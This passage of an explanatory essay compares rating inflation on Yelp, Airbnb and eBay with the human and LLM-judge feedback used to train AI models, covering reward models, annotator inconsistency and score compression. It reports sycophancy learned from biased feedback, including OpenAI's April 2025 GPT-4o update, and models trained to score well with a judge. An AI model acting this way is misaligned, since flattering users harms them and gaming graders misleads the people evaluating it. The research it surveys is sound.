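A platform can also keep its rating form and give some answers more weight. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, analysed 4.7 million restaurant ratings from Yelp and found that a rater's usual score predicted a given rating better than the restaurant's average did. A platform can correct for a rater who is always half a star too kind, but it can learn little from one who gives every restaurant five stars.

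They therefore compared the strictest quarter of raters, who averaged below 3.38, with the most generous quarter, who averaged above 4.33. For each of 3,146 much-reviewed restaurants, they drew 20 ratings from each group. They then ranked the restaurants using each group's ratings and checked the rankings against Yelp's overall scores. The strict raters correctly placed 59% of the top restaurants and the generous raters 49%, compared with 24% for guessing. For the bottom restaurants, the figures were 56% and 52%, and there was little difference in the middle.

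The benchmark is an average of Yelp ratings, so the test shows who best predicts that average, which may not be the same as quality. The results were very similar when Stoikov and colleagues excluded both groups' ratings from the benchmark. A bigger worry is that restaurants would have reason to try to win over the strict raters if they knew whose opinions counted.

Written reviews may preserve distinctions that star ratings have lost. Safari measured how warmly guests had written about each Airbnb listing before 2025 and tracked the listing's displayed rating over the next year. Listings whose reviews were one standard deviation warmer gained about 0.01 stars relative to similar listings. To avoid finding a pattern by chance, Safari fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 17 markets set aside for this test. Warmer text predicted no change for listings that received no new reviews,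 which is consistent with later guests confirming what earlier ones had written. The effect shrank by more than half in comparisons between listings with the same host.

A hundredth of a star is too small to help someone choose a flat. The result shows that the text holds information missing from the displayed score, but gives little indication of how much. Safari also hasn't checked the automated measure of warmth against human readers' judgments.

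### Candour when ratings matter

Ratings are most useful when they decide who gets work, but that is also when they are hardest to give honestly. A bad rating then does more harm to the seller, so raters have more reason to avoid giving one. This may be why the freelance site's private scores rose once it began to publish their average. Sellers also have more reason to beg, offer discounts or cheat to get a good rating, as they do with Nguyen's bonus.

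The eBay and Airbnb rules address only raters' fear of retaliation, and the eBay data end about a year after the reform. Verbal scales go further because they make a kind exaggeration feel like a lie, but the evidence for them covers 90 days of private answers. BlaBlaCar has the most encouraging record of the group. Its ratings are public, and the average stayed fairly stable under each version of the scale, including the three years from March 2016 to early 2019. But its drivers are amateurs sharing the cost of a trip they would often make anyway, so a four-star rating doesn't threaten their livelihood as it might an Uber driver's.

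Platforms can use signals that customers don't think of as ratings instead of asking customers for more candour. In one experiment, eBay's search ranking counted it against sellers when buyers left no rating. Sellers didn't know about this measure during the experiment. If they had, they could have pressed every satisfied buyer for a rating, which would have made silence a less reliable sign of a bad sale.

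## Does the same thing happen to the human feedback behind AI models?

Few writers seem to have explicitly compared marketplace ratings with AI feedback, and the closest comparisons are informal. The economists' conclusions are about marketplaces, not AI.

Gwern Branwen's *Resorting Media Ratings* (2015) comes closest to addressing this question. Branwen lists Uber, Lyft and freelancing markets among the services where scores cluster near the top. He finds the same pattern in his own ratings of anime series, more than half of which were 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. A rating on a ten-point scale carries 3.32 bits of information if all ten scores are equally common, but only 1.58 bits if just three scores are used, each equally often. His remedy is a program that has the user choose the better of two titles at a time and computes a new ranking from the choices.

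Branwen makes no claim there about training AI. But his program uses the Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers also use to turn people's judgments into a training signal. The *‘statistical comparison’ directory* on his website lists the piece near his 2019 work on preference learning for a music-generating AI model. *Fullrank Bayesian Noisy Sorting*, a forum post that builds on his program, describes the same statistical problem in raters who disagree about two chatbot answers and in a person whose taste in food varies from day to day. *Negativity enhances positivity*, another forum post, discusses skewed Yelp and Uber ratings, but mentions AI alignment researchers only as people who might need candid feedback.

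In our own comparison, the AI model corresponds to the seller, and a paid annotator or ordinary user corresponds to the customer. The displayed score corresponds to the reward in training, or to a benchmark score when developers evaluate a finished model. The comparison is imperfect because buyers can ignore a marketplace score and sellers may not change their behaviour in response to it, whereas training software directly adjusts the model to earn more reward. A small bias in people's judgments can therefore have a large effect on the model.

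### How comparisons become a reward

AI developers could ask annotators to score each answer separately, as Uber asks riders to score trips. But Nathan Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same request. Marketplaces can rarely ask for such comparisons, because a rider can't take the same trip with two drivers.

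Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices annotators made. They then train the language model to write answers that score well.

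Only the difference between the scores matters, so a rater's uniform generosity cancels out. Suppose two answers are worth 3.6 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, and a generous rater adds 1.5 to everything. The ratings would be 5.1 and 5.9, but the scale stops at 5, so both answers get a 5. If we ask the same rater which answer is better, they would still prefer the second. If we treat these points as rewards, the gap is 0.8 with or without the added 1.5, so the formula gives the better answer the same 69% chance of being preferred.

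For the same reason, the level of a reward means nothing by itself. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) shows rewards rising during training while the reward model gets no better at separating the answers people chose from those they rejected. The paper calls this "reward inflation", but it happens without raters lowering their standards, because the formula allows all the scores to drift together.

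Raters' generosity doesn't cancel out if it favours one kind of answer. Suppose the answer worth 4.4 corrects a user's mistake, the one worth 3.6 agrees with it, and raters add a point for being agreed with. The agreeable answer now leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons instead of 31%. A model trained on such choices will learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones. Picking the answers it scored highest made Claude's feedback on users' work more sycophantic but reduced other forms of sycophancy.

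Comparisons also can't show whether both answers are bad. If two answers are worth 1.2 and 2.0, the better one has the same 69% chance of being preferred as it would if they were worth 3.6 and 4.4. When an annotator picks the less harmful of two bad pieces of medical advice, the comparison doesn't record that both were bad, whereas even a generous rating might.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

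*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. Across 500 pairs, the ratings implied the same verdict as the direct comparison only about 40% of the time.

In 27.5% of pairs, the two answers got the same rating but one won the comparison, as we'd expect if a rating scale hides small differences. But ratings bunching at the top of the scale can't explain the 17.5% of pairs where the ratings favoured one answer and the comparison was a tie, or the 14.2% where the two methods picked opposite winners.

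Much of the disagreement may be ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others. The two agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons in their table agree 63% of the time. So switching from comparisons to ratings seems to change the verdict about as often as switching annotators does.

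The choice between ratings and comparisons still affected the results of training. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human evaluators then judged the chosen answers against those from an older OpenAI model. When the evaluators made comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%. When the evaluators gave ratings instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 percentage points. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore get a more favourable result than one who tests with ratings.

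### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped make a widely used model worse. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and says changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may have contributed, so we can't tell how much the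 thumbs ratings alone increased sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

Users' feedback was biased, and training optimized the model to exploit that bias, much as an Airbnb host might test many kinds of friendliness and keep whichever earns the best reviews. This wasn't ceiling compression, because the feedback still distinguished between answers, though partly on the wrong grounds. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that users had lowered their standards either.

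Pairwise comparison might not have helped, because OpenAI's user tests already included side-by-side preferences. Those tests were also a poor alternative to the thumbs ratings, since they relied on much the same kind of approval. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model partly against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave.

### Do annotators have reasons to be kind?

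Reflected cost seems to keep ratings high on the freelance site, but it should matter much less to an annotator. Marking down a chatbot's answer doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood, and the chatbot can't retaliate.

Even so, Bansal and colleagues' annotators gave a perfect 7 to a large share of Alpaca's answers, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of them. The annotators may have thought the answers were good. If they were being too kind, it wasn't because they felt guilty about a worker's income.

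The closest evidence on politeness comes from survey research. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite studies showing that people who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They are being polite to the person asking rather than to whoever is being rated, so their answers are less reliable but not necessarily more generous.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such unreliability in two public datasets by comparing the scores each annotator gave to the same or very similar material. In the first dataset, PRISM, a fifth of the paired scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In the second, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed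 by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did, so these errors may not cancel out over many annotators as random errors tend to. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Unreliable annotators may therefore be too lenient. The pattern could also be partly arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models, and their data don't show standards falling over time.

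Annotators' incentives are less clear. Lambert's open questions about preference data include whether paid and volunteer annotators judge differently, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

### When language models do the grading

Developers often replace human evaluators with an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 5,000 requests. Each request came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges scored each answer separately, and their scores bunched near the top. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10.

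The bunching produced many ties. The table shows how often three of the judges agreed with GPT-4's preference. The last two columns are calculated from the agreement rates that Girrbach and colleagues report with and without ties.

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
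| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Doubling the length of the scale removed ties but didn't always add information. InternLM broke the ties correctly about half the time, little better than chance. Llama broke them correctly more often than not.

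Some judges' printed scores leave out information that the judges have computed. Before printing a score, a judge assigns a probability to each possible number, and Girrbach and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate an average. Suppose a judge prints 8 for two answers, having given 8 a probability of 60% each time. If the remaining 40% went to 9 for the first answer and to 7 for the second, the averages are 8.4 and 7.6, which breaks the tie. Methods based on such probabilities raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points. Showing the judge both answers at once can also help, since most answers look good on their own.

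LLM judges aren't always generous. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 of them grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven were harsher than the human graders. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that mark practice essays. But on four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters, all 11 judges tested were harsher than the raters' average on every set.

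The judges also seemed to squeeze the Brazilian scores towards the middle. They gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than humans had, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Some of this would happen with any second rater, because the essays with the highest scores include some that the first rater overrated. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other's. The pattern was clear in two of the four sets, absent in one, and reversed in the last.

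The two studies don't contradict each other, because Girrbach and colleagues found scores that were high relative to the scale, while Sunkavalli found scores that were low relative to those of human graders. One study also used chatbot answers and the other students' essays. Together they suggest that LLM judges often compress their scores into a narrow range, but that where this range falls on the scale depends on the judge and the task.

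Scores can change even when the judge and the answers stay the same. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range of numbers a judge could use, then converted the results to a 0–100 scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-5-mini's average score for the same answers was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 89.9 with an unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48. A developer who switched from the first scale to the second could mistake the four-point drop for a decline in quality.

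### Better models or softer grading?

When a model's scores rise, either its answers have improved or graders have become more lenient. Filippas and colleagues had to use employers' written comments to separate the two effects. AI developers can do this more easily by keeping old answers and having them graded again.

Suppose last year's model averaged 7.2 and this year's averages 8.1, but the judge has changed. The developer gives last year's answers to the new judge, which scores them 7.8. The answers haven't changed, so 0.6 of the 0.9-point rise comes from softer grading and 0.3 from better answers. With human annotators, the developer can mix old answers with new ones without revealing which are which.

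In Sunkavalli's audit, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. A school that switched judges between two year groups could have concluded that its students had become much worse writers. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. Regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change needed about 100. Regrading early is safer because providers can withdraw a judge, as one did partway through the study.

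This method has weaknesses too. If the new judge gives nearly everything the top score, a real improvement will look small or not show up at all. A single correction also fails if the new judge scores weak answers higher than the old judge did but strong answers lower. And if developers have trained the new model to score well with that judge, its answers may get higher scores without being better.

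Checking what the model actually achieved avoids the last problem. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customer-service tasks, where a program can inspect the final database to see whether the AI agent did what the customer wanted. A judge with generic instructions passed 17.3% of the runs that had failed. Instructions developed from runs with known outcomes cut this to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs. This kind of check works for a flight booking or a piece of code. But, as Lambert points out, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as with a poem or the tone of a reply, and in those cases they have no such record to check.
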